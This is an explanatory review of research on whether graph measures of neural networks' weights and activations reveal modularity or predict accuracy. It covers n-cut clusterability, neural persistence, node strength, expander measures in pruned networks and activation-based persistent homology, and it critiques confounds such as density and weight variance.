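To divide a weight graph into $k$ groups, Filan and colleagues compute the $k$ eigenvectors of the normalized Laplacian with the smallest eigenvalues. Each neuron has one entry in each eigenvector, and these $k$ numbers serve as its coordinates, which tends to put strongly connected neurons close together. They group the resulting points with k-means and compute the n-cut of the grouping. They then cluster shuffled copies of the network in the same way to see how often shuffling gives an n-cut as low as the real network's.

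The n-cut is easier to interpret when divided by $k$, which gives the share of a group's total edge weight that leads to other groups, averaged over the groups. For the two joined triangles, this average is 1/7, or about 14%.

*Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), which *Clusterability in Neural Networks* later replaced, used four groups and 320 shuffles per network. The networks had four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, and pruning removed 90% of their weights. They learned to classify handwritten digits (MNIST), small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) or greyscale versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs. For each dataset, ten networks trained normally and ten trained with dropout, which reduces overfitting by switching off random neurons at each training step.

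| Dataset | Dropout | Beat all 320 shuffles | Weight leaving groups | Same, shuffled | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | No | 10 of 10 | 47.0% | 49.8% | 98.3% | 89.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 43.2% | 50.3% | 86.3% | 86.9% |
| MNIST | No | 7 of 10 | 50.0% | 51.1% | 100% | 98.4% |
| MNIST | Yes | 10 of 10 | 46.0% | 51.0% | 96.7% | 97.9% |
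| CIFAR-10 | No | 1 of 10 | 51.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 41.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Yes | 9 of 10 | 46.0% | 49.9% | 42.7% | 42.2% |

Without dropout, five of the ten CIFAR-10 networks were less clusterable than all of their shuffled versions. The Fashion-MNIST effect is statistically clear but small. About half of each group's weight connects to neurons outside the group, and shuffling raises that share by only 3 percentage points.

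Networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST gave similar results with 4, 7 and 10 groups, but none was significantly clusterable with two. Part of the difference between trained and shuffled networks may come from neurons with unusually large weights, which the shuffle does not preserve.

In 2021, Filan and colleagues applied the test to six well-known vision models trained on ImageNet, this time with 12 groups and 100 shuffles. Every model had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its shuffles. The differences were again small: the share of weight leaving the groups differed by between 0.3 and 5.1 percentage points.

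### What makes weights cluster

Clusterability develops when a network learns something, and updating weights alone does not seem to produce it. Filan and colleagues trained networks on 60,000 images of random pixels with random labels, too many to memorize. Before pruning, these networks were no more clusterable than untrained ones, and after pruning they were no more clusterable than copies with shuffled weights. With only 3,000 random images, all ten networks trained without dropout memorized the labels and were more clusterable than every shuffled copy.

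The structure of the task also matters. In one experiment, each image contained two digits side by side. When the digits were the same, the network only had to name the digit, and real and shuffled networks differed by 0.9 percentage points. When the digits were unrelated, the network had to give the last digit of their sum, and the difference was 6.0 points. This fits the idea that neurons form groups when they can work on separate parts of a problem.

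Pruning lowered the n-cut in most of the feedforward networks, but it also lowered the n-cut of shuffled copies, since sparse graphs are easier to divide. Another shuffle moved only the surviving weights and left the pruned positions empty. The real networks were still more clusterable than these copies, which were more clusterable than fully shuffled ones. So both the choice of which weights to remove and the arrangement of the remaining ones contributed to clusterability.

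Penalizing large weights did not affect clusterability consistently. An L1 penalty, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, made pruned MNIST networks far less clusterable than chance, with 84% of the weight running between groups, compared with 23% in shuffled copies. This is likely because such a network has only a few strong weights, which must form continuous paths from input to output for the network to work. Shuffling scatters those weights into nearly separate pieces. An L2 penalty, which adds up the squares of the weights, made small convolutional networks more clusterable before pruning but not after.

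Dropout had the most consistent effect in feedforward networks, and it was also necessary for clusterability in VGG, a larger convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. With pruning but no dropout, VGG was much less clusterable than its shuffled versions. With both pruning and dropout, each of the five trained networks was more clusterable than all 50 of its shuffled versions.

Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, found that dropout raised the modularity score $Q$ more than L1 or L2 penalties did. They had expected dropout to reduce modularity, and the result is surprising because dropout should discourage a neuron from relying on a few partners. They trained 270 small networks on MNIST with varying amounts of dropout, L1 and L2, and kept the 249 that reached at least 80% accuracy. For each hidden layer, they built functional graphs and searched for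 the division into modules with the highest $Q$.

The number of groups hardly changed, but the neurons within each group became more alike. Lange and colleagues conclude that dropout produces near-copies of neurons, perhaps so that one can replace another that is switched off. They suggest that this redundancy may also explain the effect on weight graphs. If so, a low n-cut in a network trained with dropout partly reflects duplication and is weak evidence about whether different groups have different functions.

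### Weights, activations and function can give different modules

Lange and colleagues also compared ways of deciding which neurons belong together. Upstream measures compare how neurons respond to inputs, for instance whether their activations vary together. Downstream measures compare how changes in the neurons' activations affect the network's output or error. Two neurons might both respond to a slanted stroke while one pushes the output towards "1" and the other towards "7", which would make them similar upstream and different downstream.

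The upstream measures mostly grouped neurons in similar ways, as did the downstream measures, but the groupings differed largely between the two families. The same difference existed in untrained networks, and training reduced it only slightly. The modules identified in a network therefore depend on the method used.

In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues tested whether groups of neurons found from weights or from activations do anything distinctive. They disabled one group at a time by setting its neurons' weights to zero, measured how much accuracy fell, and compared that drop with the drops from disabling 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer. They also constructed the image that excites each group most strongly. If one image can excite all the neurons in a group, those neurons probably respond to related features.

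Both methods found more highly important groups than chance would produce. In VGG-16, an ImageNet model, the typical weight-based group was also more important than a random one. In the VGG trained on CIFAR-10, a few groups were unusually important, but disabling the typical weight-based group did less damage than disabling a random group.

Groups often responded to shared visual features, but they rarely specialized in particular classes. Weight-based and activation-based groups scored about equally well overall. Hod and colleagues compared the two methods' scores but not the membership of their groups, so this result is compatible with the disagreement Lange and colleagues found.

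### Communities in Llama models

The closest work on language models is Bhandari, Chen and Gao's *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities* (2025). They studied Meta's Llama, its chat version and the related model Vicuna, each with about 7 billion weights. In their graphs, each node is a whole weight matrix, such as the one that computes the queries in a given layer's attention heads.

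They collected 174 sets of multiple-choice questions and asked ChatGPT 3.5 which of 53 cognitive skills each question required. For each set, they pruned the model to find which weights it needed to answer those questions. Combining these results gave each weight matrix a profile of the skills that depend on it. They linked matrices with overlapping profiles and grouped them into communities using the Louvain method, which moves nodes between groups to raise $Q$. Because the method is partly random, they ran it 100 times and combined the results.

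They also built a graph of the skills, linking those that relied on the same matrices, and compared its communities with four categories from cognitive science: memory, executive function, language and social cognition. The communities matched the categories no better than chance, scoring from about −0.05 to 0.08 on a scale where 1 means identical groupings and 0 is the score expected from random ones.

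The communities of matrices had significantly different mixtures of skills. This is weak evidence of specialization, because Bhandari and colleagues used the skill profiles to form the communities.

As a more independent test, the models were fine-tuned on questions that matched a community's skills, varying which matrices could change. Updating the matching community changed the weights most, but did not clearly improve accuracy over updating a random set of the same size. Updating all the matrices gave the highest accuracy.

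The random sets were not very different from the communities, however. Each replacement was a matrix of the same type from one or two layers away, and neighbouring layers may do similar work. The experiment therefore shows that the exact boundaries of the communities did not matter for fine-tuning, but it could have missed specialization on a coarser scale. It also does not test whether more modular language models are more capable, since the three models are close relatives of the same size. (Other researchers have grouped attention heads instead, as discussed later.)

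### Are more modular networks more accurate?

Very few studies have correlated modularity with test performance across many networks. In the most direct one, *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks*, Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2017) trained 300 small networks for each combination of settings and measured each network's $Q$ and its error on new data. Neurons in the same layer have no edges between them, so before measuring $Q$ the researchers built a new graph in which the edge between two neurons is weighted by the number of neighbours they share.

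The training data came from three independent networks placed side by side, so the best solution had exactly three modules. Networks with higher $Q$ had lower error in all but one of the combinations. The strongest correlation was −0.61, which means $Q$ accounted for 37% of the variation in error. Watanabe and colleagues then made the inputs to the three parts depend on one another. The correlation stayed between −0.56 and −0.72 under weak and moderate dependence, weakened to about zero under strong dependence, and was slightly positive (0.14) at the strongest level they tested.

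Watanabe and colleagues also trained 300 networks on real statistics from 1,905 Japanese municipalities, such as births, marriages and unemployment, and found a correlation of effectively zero (−0.028). In the artificial task, any connection between the three parts was a mistake, so $Q$ measured how closely a network had recovered a solution known to be modular. Nobody knows whether the municipal data have such a solution. The number of edges that survived the threshold may have affected both $Q$ and error in the artificial task, and they did not control for it.

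In *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular*, n-cut was roughly independent of accuracy among networks trained on the same dataset with the same method. Each group had only ten similar networks, so a modest relationship would be easy to miss.

Pooling networks trained in different ways would be misleading. In the first table above, dropout lowers the n-cut on all three datasets and nearly eliminates the generalization gap. The gap falls from 9.0 points to slightly below zero on Fashion-MNIST, and from 23.5 points to 0.5 on CIFAR-10. Across all 60 networks, a low n-cut would appear to predict a small gap, but dropout causes both. The n-cut would predict test accuracy poorly, because dropout lowered accuracy on two of the three datasets.

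The memorization experiment is an even clearer counterexample. In the 2020 version, networks that had memorized random labels had 47% of their weight leaving the groups, the same as networks trained on Fashion-MNIST without dropout. Random labels give a network nothing to generalize, so with ten classes these networks would have a generalization gap of about 90 points, which cannot be detected from their clusterability.

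At first sight, the six ImageNet models show the opposite, a perfect link between clusterability and accuracy:

| Model | Weight leaving groups | Same, shuffled | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-V3 | 24.2% | 24.5% | 77.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 34.4% | 34.9% | 74.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 52.7% | 53.1% | 72.2% |
| VGG-19 | 61.1% | 63.8% | 70.9% |
| VGG-16 | 65.0% | 68.4% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 65.8% | 70.9% | 68.2% |

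The more clusterable a model is, the more accurate it is, without exception. But the shuffled versions have the same clusterability ranking, even though shuffling destroys the learned arrangement of the weights, so the ranking must come mostly from the models' designs, which differ in depth, width and how layers connect. The drop in n-cut relative to the shuffled versions better reflects what training added, and it is largest in the three least accurate models.

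### Making networks more modular on purpose

The most direct way to test whether clusterability helps is to increase it and then measure accuracy. Filan and colleagues did this in two ways. The one that needs less computation changes only the starting weights. They randomly assigned each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then multiplied the weights between neurons with different tags by 0.6 and those between neurons with the same tag by 4.6. These factors keep the average size of the weights unchanged. They then trained the networks as usual.

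In pruned MNIST networks, this lowered the share of weight leaving the groups from 74% to 48%, while test accuracy went from 98.4% to 98.3%. On Fashion-MNIST, the share fell from 72% to 52%, and accuracy went from 89.4% to 89.3%. These changes in clusterability had practically no effect on accuracy, though they are several times larger than the differences between real and shuffled networks. In convolutional networks, the method barely changed clusterability, so it could not test whether clusterability affects accuracy there.

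Filan and colleagues' other method adds a penalty on the second, third and fourth eigenvalues of the normalized Laplacian, which are small when the graph is easy to divide. They tried it on small networks that classified digits shrunk to 7 by 7 pixels. Without pruning, accuracy was about the same with the penalty (95.9%) as without it (95.7%). With pruning, the penalty lowered accuracy from 93.4% to 89.6%, which is over 50% more errors, though they say that little accuracy is lost. Training accuracy fell by a similar amount, so the penalty seems to have limited what the networks could learn and left the generalization gap about the same.

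This agrees with the results for wiring chosen before training, where Arya and Lee found that error fell as communities became less separate.

Tasks that divide into independent parts are again the exception. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained small networks to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. Ordinary training mixed the four inputs together in the hidden layers. Adding random noise that grew with each neuron's activation separated them into four channels, and so did the penalty

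$$L = \sum_{i,j} W_{ij}^2\, h_j^2$$

where $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $W_{ij}$ is its weight to neuron $i$ in the next layer, and the sum covers all layers. The penalty makes it expensive for a neuron to be active and strongly connected at the same time.

Even on this task, stronger noise during training made the networks more modular but also increased their test error. With noise added during testing, however, networks trained with the new penalty had lower error than networks trained with L2, but only when they had seen enough examples to become modular. Networks that began with separate channels could also learn a function built from separate parts and apply it well outside the range of their training data.

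Discovering the modules takes a lot of data. To learn that an output does not depend on a particular input, a network needs closely spaced examples, and the number needed to cover the input space grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Qian and colleagues found this exponential growth in their experiments. Their penalty therefore cannot help a network generalize from few examples unless the network starts training with the right modules.

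## Do graph measures of the weights say more than simpler statistics?

Many properties of a trained network can be measured without a graph, such as the mean and variance of its weights and its density, the share of weights left after pruning. Graph measures often depend on these properties as well as on how the weights are arranged. Filan and colleagues separated the effect of arrangement by comparing each network with shuffled copies of itself, but many papers that link graph measures to accuracy make no such comparison. Later checks found that one well-known measure, neural persistence, mostly reflects the variance of the weights, and that expander measures of pruned networks mostly reflect density. The decisive check is missing for node strength. However, a graph that joins all the layers of a pruned network does seem to contain information that density doesn't.

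A correlation with accuracy can be real and still add nothing. Suppose a graph measure $g$ has a correlation of 0.60 with accuracy $y$. The variance of the weights, $c$, has a correlation of 0.63 with accuracy and 0.95 with the graph measure. The partial correlation estimates how closely $g$ and $y$ are related after accounting for $c$:

$$r_{gy \cdot c} = \frac{r_{gy} - r_{gc}\, r_{cy}}{\sqrt{(1 - r_{gc}^2)(1 - r_{cy}^2)}}$$

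Here it is 0.01, so someone who already knows the variance would learn almost nothing about accuracy from the graph measure. A related test is to predict accuracy from the simpler statistic alone, then from the statistic and the graph measure together, and check whether R-squared rises on networks not used for fitting. Shuffling the weights tests whether a measure depends on their arrangement. If its value always stays the same after shuffling, it contains no information about the arrangement, however well it correlates with accuracy.

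### Node strength

The strength of neuron $k$ is the sum of all its incoming and outgoing weights, with their signs:

$$s_k = \sum_j w_{kj} + \sum_i w_{ik}$$

where $j$ runs over the previous layer and $i$ over the next. Scabini and Bruno (2021), in *Structure and Performance of Fully Connected Neural Networks*, computed strength and seven other measures for every hidden neuron in 4,000 trained networks. They trained 1,000 networks on each of four sets of greyscale images: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a collection of textures. All the networks had hidden layers of 200 and 100 neurons and trained for 30 passes through the data in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed, so model size, density and training time cannot explain the results.

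The study averaged each measure over each of the two hidden layers and compared the 100 most accurate Fashion-MNIST networks with the 100 least accurate. If average strength in one layer is plotted against average strength in the other, a straight line would separate the two groups almost perfectly. Three other measures separated the groups about as well, but three more, including two based on the distances between neurons, did not.

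The result for strength does not depend on the graph, however. The average strength of a layer with $n$ neurons is

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1}{n}\Big(\text{sum of all incoming weights} + \text{sum of all outgoing weights}\Big)$$

and it stays the same however the weights are distributed among the neurons. Shuffling the weights within each layer would not change it at all. Scabini and Bruno therefore found that accurate and inaccurate networks differ in their average weight, which requires no graph theory to calculate.

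Some of Scabini and Bruno's other measures probably reflect the same difference. They dropped two as redundant because their correlations with strength were above 0.8. They also measured clustering, using a version suited to layered networks, on a graph that kept only the positive weights and ignored their sizes. A network with a higher average weight tends to have more positive weights, so its neurons share more neighbours by chance. When they sorted the neurons into six types, clustering rose almost in step with strength, from 0.57 in the lowest-strength type to 0.89 in the highest-strength type on MNIST.

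Subgraph centrality counts the routes that leave a neuron and return to it. One type of neuron scored far higher on this measure than the others, although its strength was not unusual, and it was more common in inaccurate networks. Scabini and Bruno suggest that these neurons may have become saturated during training. But more or larger positive weights also raise subgraph centrality, and Scabini and Bruno did not compare any of the measures with the mean or variance of the weights.

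These networks also provide little evidence about generalization. On MNIST, average accuracy was 80.6% in training and 78.8% in testing, and the gaps on the other datasets were smaller. The measures therefore separated networks that had learned the task from networks that had not. Scabini and Bruno drew the starting weights from a wide range, −0.9 to 0.9, to get a variety of outcomes. Even the best 100 Fashion-MNIST networks averaged only 81.0%, compared with about 89% for the networks that Filan and colleagues trained in the ordinary way.

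La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks via Complex Networks*, compared strength with individual weights. They trained hundreds to thousands of small networks on MNIST and grouped them into bands of 10 percentage points of test accuracy, with at least 50 networks in each. The distribution of individual weights looked much the same in accurate and inaccurate networks. The distribution of strength widened as accuracy rose, and in some layers it split into two peaks, with few neurons having strength near zero. Layer fluctuation, the standard deviation of strength across a layer, also tended to be larger in accurate networks.

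Strength can reveal something that a plot of single weights hides. La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues showed in *Deep Neural Networks as Complex Networks* (2022) that, in an untrained network whose weights are independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the strength of a neuron with $K$ connections has variance $K\sigma^2$. In that case, strength adds nothing to the variance of the weights. Training can change this by making the weights of each neuron resemble one another. If any two of a neuron's weights have correlation $r$, the variance of its strength is

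$$\text{Var}(s) = K\sigma^2\,[1 + (K-1)\,r]$$

If a neuron has 300 connections, a correlation of only 0.01 among their weights doubles the spread of strength without changing the distribution of single weights. Strength would then provide information about how the weights are arranged. However, a small shift in the average weight would also be hard to see in a plot of single weights, and it would shift strength by 300 times as much. Shuffling the weights could distinguish these explanations because it removes the correlation but preserves the average. The 2021 paper does not include this test.

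Training time is a more serious problem. Many of the less accurate networks were ones that La Malfa and colleagues had stopped training early, so a wide distribution of strength may only reflect longer training. The pattern also depended on the starting weights. When these were widely spread, the most accurate fully connected networks instead had an unusually narrow distribution of strength.

The 2022 paper reports that an extended set of measures separates low- from high-performing networks. One new measure, "neurons strength", is the sum a neuron computes before applying its nonlinear function, so it describes the network's response to particular inputs more than the graph's shape. In 2024, La Malfa and colleagues found that their measures distinguish networks by architecture, depth and activation function. Designers already know these properties, so the finding does not help them predict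 accuracy.

### Neural persistence

Bastian Rieck and colleagues introduced neural persistence in 2019 as a measure of complexity that requires only a network's weights. It applies persistent homology to one layer at a time. The first step is to take the absolute value of every weight and divide it by the largest in the network, so that all values lie between 0 and 1. As connections enter from strongest to weakest, the method keeps each one that joins two separate components. The connections it keeps form the maximum spanning tree, which links all the neurons without loops and has the greatest possible total weight. With $T$ for the set of weights in this tree, neural persistence is

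$$\text{NP}_p = \Big(1 + \sum_{w \in T} (1 - w)^p\Big)^{1/p}$$

where $p$ is usually 2. The 1 accounts for the single component that remains at the end. Rieck and colleagues divide each layer's value by a theoretical maximum that depends on its size, then average over the layers.

Neural persistence can depend on how a layer's weights are arranged, even when their variance stays the same. For example, a layer might have inputs A and B, outputs X, Y and Z, and weights of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, with the four largest connecting both inputs to X and Y. The three largest weights join A, B, X and Y, the 0.7 only closes a loop, and Z joins through the 0.2. Neural persistence is then $\sqrt{1 + 0 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.64} = 1.30$, before dividing by the maximum. If the 0.7 and 0.2 change places, Z joins through the 0.7 and the result falls to 1.07.

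Rieck and colleagues proposed using neural persistence for early stopping. Developers often end training when accuracy stops improving on a validation set, a group of labelled examples held back from training. If they instead ended it when neural persistence stopped growing, they could train on all their labelled examples.

*Addressing caveats of neural persistence with deep graph persistence* (Girrbach, Christensen and colleagues, 2023) shows that neural persistence depends mainly on the size of each neuron's strongest connection relative to the largest weight in the network. This is because every neuron must have at least one connection in the tree, and for most neurons this is their strongest connection. Persistence is high when large weights are concentrated on a few neurons, because the remaining neurons have only weak connections. It is low when the rescaled weights have a high variance,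 because most neurons then have at least one fairly large weight.

To test this, they first trained linear classifiers, which have only one layer of weights, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and EMNIST, a larger collection of handwritten characters. Shuffling the weights changed neural persistence by far more than it varied between training runs, so neural persistence does depend on how the weights are arranged. Yet across the 20 classifiers for each dataset, the logarithm of the weights' variance accounted for about 99% of the variation in neural persistence. Girrbach and colleagues explain that classifiers trained on the same images rely on the same pixels, so their large weights are in the same places and the classifiers differ mainly in the variance of their weights.

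They also trained 1,440 deeper networks with two to four layers of weights, 20 for each combination of dataset and design. Shuffling significantly changed neural persistence in the first layer for 60 of the 72 combinations, but in none of the 144 tests on later layers. With 20 networks per test, small effects could have gone unnoticed, but most of the changes were no larger than the variation between training runs. Among networks with the same design and dataset, the logarithm of the variance accounted for 93% to 99.9% of the variation in neural persistence.

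The later layers may still have structure that neural persistence misses, since many of Filan and colleagues' networks had lower n-cuts than their shuffled copies. The n-cut uses every connection in the network and compares whole groups of neurons, while neural persistence uses mostly the strongest connection of each neuron and treats each layer separately.

The variance of the weights worked as well as neural persistence for early stopping. Girrbach and colleagues applied the same stopping rule to both, with many settings for how long to wait before stopping. On average, the variance rule ended training 1.3 to 2.3 passes through the data later, and test accuracy was 0.002 to 0.019 percentage points higher. These differences in accuracy are negligible, and variance is much easier to compute. Girrbach and colleagues also could not reproduce the original early-stopping results, even with Rieck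 and colleagues' code and advice.

Rieck and colleagues had also found that neural persistence distinguishes MNIST networks trained with dropout, with batch normalization (which rescales activations during training), and with neither. Variance distinguished them just as well, but neither measure did so on Fashion-MNIST. Dividing neural persistence by its theoretical maximum does not fully correct for layer size. When Girrbach and colleagues drew random weights from the same distribution, larger layers still had lower neural persistence.

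They proposed a repair called deep graph persistence. It first standardizes the weights of each layer by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation, then rescales their absolute values to lie between 0 and 1. For every pair of an input $a$ and an output $b$, it finds the path through the network whose weakest connection is as strong as possible:

$$\Theta(a,b) = \max_{\text{paths } a \to b}\ \min_{e\, \in\, \text{path}} \bar{w}_e$$

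where $\bar{w}_e$ is the rescaled weight of connection $e$. The values of $\Theta$ form a single layer of direct connections from inputs to outputs, and the formula for neural persistence then applies to this layer. The new measure covers the whole network at once and had no consistent relationship with the variance of the weights.

Removing the dependence on variance made the measure less redundant, but no better than neural persistence for early stopping. Average test accuracy under the two stopping rules differed by at most 0.006 points. Girrbach and colleagues conclude that it remains unclear whether the weights alone are enough to assess generalization.

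Deep graph persistence was more useful for detecting corrupted images, in a version that multiplies each weight by the activation passing through it. With batches of 100 CIFAR-10 images, it detected random (Gaussian) noise 51% of the time, compared with 19% for a method based on the network's output probabilities and 38% for the best other method. It was less successful with blur, rotation and zoom. This version requires running the network on data, as do the persistent-homology methods for activations discussed in the next section.

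### Expansion in pruned networks

Pruning can leave a layer in which some groups of neurons have few connections to the rest. An expander is a graph that avoids such bottlenecks even though it has few edges. One way to measure the worst bottleneck is

$$h = \min_S \frac{\text{edges leaving } S}{\text{total degree of } S}$$

where $S$ ranges over all groups with at most half of the graph's total degree. For the two joined triangles, $h$ is 1/7, because the bridge is the only edge that leaves either triangle. The n-cut adds up the same ratio over groups, so a strongly modular network is a poor expander. Anyone who expects both modularity and expansion to improve accuracy therefore has to explain how a network could benefit from opposite properties.

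The spectrum provides bounds on $h$ without a search for the worst group. If $\alpha_2$ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the normalized Laplacian, the Cheeger inequality states that

$$\frac{h^2}{2} \leq \alpha_2 \leq 2h$$

A large eigenvalue thus rules out a severe bottleneck. *Graph Expansion in Pruned Recurrent Neural Network Layers Preserve Performance* (Kalra, Mitra and colleagues, 2024) argues that this lets information flow freely through a sparse network. If every group of neurons has many connections to the rest, no part of the input gets trapped in one region.

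The usual measure for pruned networks is the difference of bound, which Bithika Pal and colleagues introduced in 2022. In a graph where every node has degree $d$, the largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix is $d$. Let $\hat{\mu}$ be the largest absolute value among the other eigenvalues, also excluding $-d$, which always occurs in a two-layer graph. The difference of bound is

$$\Delta r = 2\sqrt{d-1} - \hat{\mu}$$

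A graph is called a Ramanujan graph if this is zero or positive. Large graphs of a given degree cannot have a $\hat{\mu}$ much below $2\sqrt{d-1}$, so Ramanujan graphs are close to the best possible expanders. The nodes in a pruned layer rarely all have the same degree, so researchers use the average degree for $d$. Duc Hoang and colleagues later proposed a version that averages over regular parts of the graph and another, the weighted spectral gap, that includes the sizes of the weights.

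Kalra and colleagues extended the approach to recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, feeding each step's result into the next. They pruned the smallest weights in rounds and report that accuracy holds up while the layers satisfy a Ramanujan-type bound, then drops sharply. They suggest using the bound to decide when to stop pruning. But each round of pruning also lowers density, so the drop does not show that poor expansion caused it.

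The difference of bound also depends directly on density, because its term $2\sqrt{d-1}$ depends only on the average degree $d$, which is proportional to density in a layer of fixed size. Cunegatti, Farina and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Sparse Neural Networks from their Topology via Multipartite Graph Representations*, compared the expander measures of each layer with its density. The correlation was almost always above 0.9 for the difference of bound and its averaged version, and slightly lower for the weighted spectral gap.

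They then tested which measure better predicts the ranking of pruning methods. They created 1,260 sparse networks from seven methods, three image datasets, four convolutional designs and five sparsity levels from 60% to 98%, with three training runs for each combination. Every method removed weights before training. Four methods scored the weights to decide which to keep, and three removed weights at random, each dividing the removals among the layers differently.

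For a given design, dataset and sparsity, the networks have about the same overall density but can differ in average layer density. Suppose two layers have 100 and 900 weights and pruning keeps 100 in total. Keeping 10 and 90 gives an average layer density of 10%, while keeping 50 in each gives 28%. The table below uses rank-biased overlap to compare each measure's ranking of the seven methods with their ranking by accuracy. The score is 1 for identical rankings and gives more importance to the top places.

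| Network | Average layer density | Difference of bound | Averaged version | Weighted spectral gap | Mixture of 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv-6 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| ResNet-32 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
| Wide-ResNet-28-2 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

Density did about as well as the two unweighted expander measures. The weighted spectral gap did better than density on ResNet-20 and ResNet-32 and worse on the other two networks. Its advantage disappeared when Cunegatti and colleagues ranked only the four scoring methods. In that comparison, the weighted spectral gap scored 0.33 on ResNet-20 and 0.42 on ResNet-32, while density scored 0.44 and 0.42. Expander measures had a clearer advantage on both ResNets at 98% sparsity, the highest level tested, possibly because bottlenecks matter more when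 so few weights are left.

### Joining the layers into one graph

Cunegatti and colleagues suspected that the layer-by-layer graphs were part of the problem. If pruning removes all of a neuron's outgoing weights but keeps ten incoming ones, those ten still count towards density and improve the connectivity of their own layer, but they cannot affect the network's output. A graph of that layer alone cannot reveal this because it leaves out the neuron's outgoing weights.

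They therefore built a multipartite graph that joins all the layers from input to output, using the outputs of each layer as the inputs of the next. In convolutional layers, each node is one position in one channel, and an edge exists wherever a surviving filter weight links an input position to an output position. The graph also includes connections that skip layers.

They computed 16 features from this graph. Some count dead ends, such as neurons with no outgoing edges and the useless edges that lead to them. Others describe degrees, total edge weights, separate pieces, or the spectrum. They adjusted the features for the size of the graph and used them to predict the relative drop in accuracy, which is one minus the ratio of the sparse network's accuracy to the unpruned network's. They tested eight linear regression methods on networks left out of the fitting and averaged the results.

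The scores below are adjusted R-squared, which penalizes additional features. The first comparison uses the standard layer-wise graph, whose nodes on the input side are individual filter positions. The second uses a layer-wise graph with whole channels as nodes.

| Sparsity | Standard layer-wise graph | Channel-based layer-wise graph | End-to-end graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
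| 80% | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| 95% | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.50 |
| 98% | 0.28 | 0.47 | 0.59 |

Overall density is constant within each row, so it cannot explain why the end-to-end graph did better. This is the strongest evidence so far that a graph of the weights can contain information beyond the share of weights that survive.

However, the comparison leaves out other simple predictors. For example, Cunegatti and colleagues did not test a regression that used only the network's design and each layer's density. Each row mixes four designs of very different sizes, and the smaller ones lose more accuracy when pruned, so features that help to identify the design could predict much of the drop. At 98% sparsity, ResNet-20 keeps only about 5,400 of its 270,000 weights, while Conv-6 keeps about 46,000 of its 2.3 million. On CIFAR-100, one pruning method reduced ResNet-20's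 accuracy from 66.4% to 31.2% at that sparsity, but Conv-6's only from 68.5% to 52.2%.

With the design fixed and sparsity varying, the end-to-end graph's advantage shrank. It scored 0.72 to 0.83, compared with 0.65 to 0.75 for the standard layer-wise graph. Sparsity strongly affects accuracy, so any feature that reflects sparsity will predict well in this setting. The spectral features correlated strongly with the accuracy drop when sparsity varied but weakly when it was fixed, as one would expect if density were responsible for their success.

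No single feature worked well in every case. Node degrees and edge weights were the most informative at 60% and 80% sparsity, while dead ends and disconnected pieces mattered more at higher sparsity. The best features also differed between network architectures, with dead ends being especially informative in ResNet-20 and ResNet-32.

Cunegatti and colleagues therefore combined all 16 features to rank the pruning methods, weighting each feature by its importance for that design and sparsity. The ranking holds design, dataset and sparsity fixed, so it is a stricter test than the regressions. The combination clearly beat density on ResNet-20 and ResNet-32, did slightly better on Wide-ResNet-28-2, and did worse on Conv-6. But they estimated each feature's importance from the same networks that they ranked, whereas density needed no fitting. A fairer test would estimate feature importance on some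 designs and rank the methods on others.

The end-to-end graph also takes a lot of computation to build, because a single filter weight can become about a thousand edges when the filter slides over a 32-by-32 image. At high sparsity, a much simpler measure, the share of surviving weights that lie on at least one path from input to output, might capture much of the benefit. Other researchers already use this kind of count to measure the effective sparsity of pruned networks. Adding it to layer density in the regression would show whether the remaining graph features contribute anything more.

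## Do graphs of correlated activations predict the gap between training and test accuracy?

Neural persistence applies persistent homology to a network's weights and mostly reflects their variance. Persistent homology can also be applied to functional graphs, whose edges depend on how neurons respond to data. This approach predicted the generalization gap moderately well on one set of small image classifiers and very well on another. But measurements of the distance from training examples to the decision boundary are simpler and predicted the gap better on the same networks. It is also unclear from the published results how much of the approach's success comes from detecting a network's depth.

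### From activations to a predicted gap

Ballester and colleagues first run a trained network on 2,000 randomly chosen training images. They then draw 3,000 neurons. A neuron's chance of selection increases with the number of images for which it has the largest activation in the whole network, and neurons that never have the largest activation share a small remaining probability. Because there are only 2,000 images, at most 2,000 neurons can have the largest activation for at least one image, so at least 1,000 of the neurons drawn never have it.

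Next, they build the functional graph of these neurons, where the distance between two neurons is one minus the absolute value of their correlation. They then apply persistent homology, adding the shortest edges first. Suppose four neurons form a ring in which neighbours have a correlation of 0.7 and opposite neurons have a correlation of 0.5. A loop appears at distance 0.3, when edges connect the neighbours, and disappears at 0.5, when edges connect the opposite neurons.

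Components die at long distances when the neurons are weakly correlated. Ballester and colleagues suggest that such neurons have learned more varied features, which should help the network generalize. They do not test this interpretation separately.

They reduce the list of births and deaths, called a persistence diagram, to a few summaries $s_1, \dots, s_k$, such as the mean and standard deviation of the births and deaths. They repeat the process for 20 draws of neurons, combine the results, and fit a linear regression:

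$$\text{predicted gap} = c_0 + c_1 s_1 + \dots + c_k s_k$$

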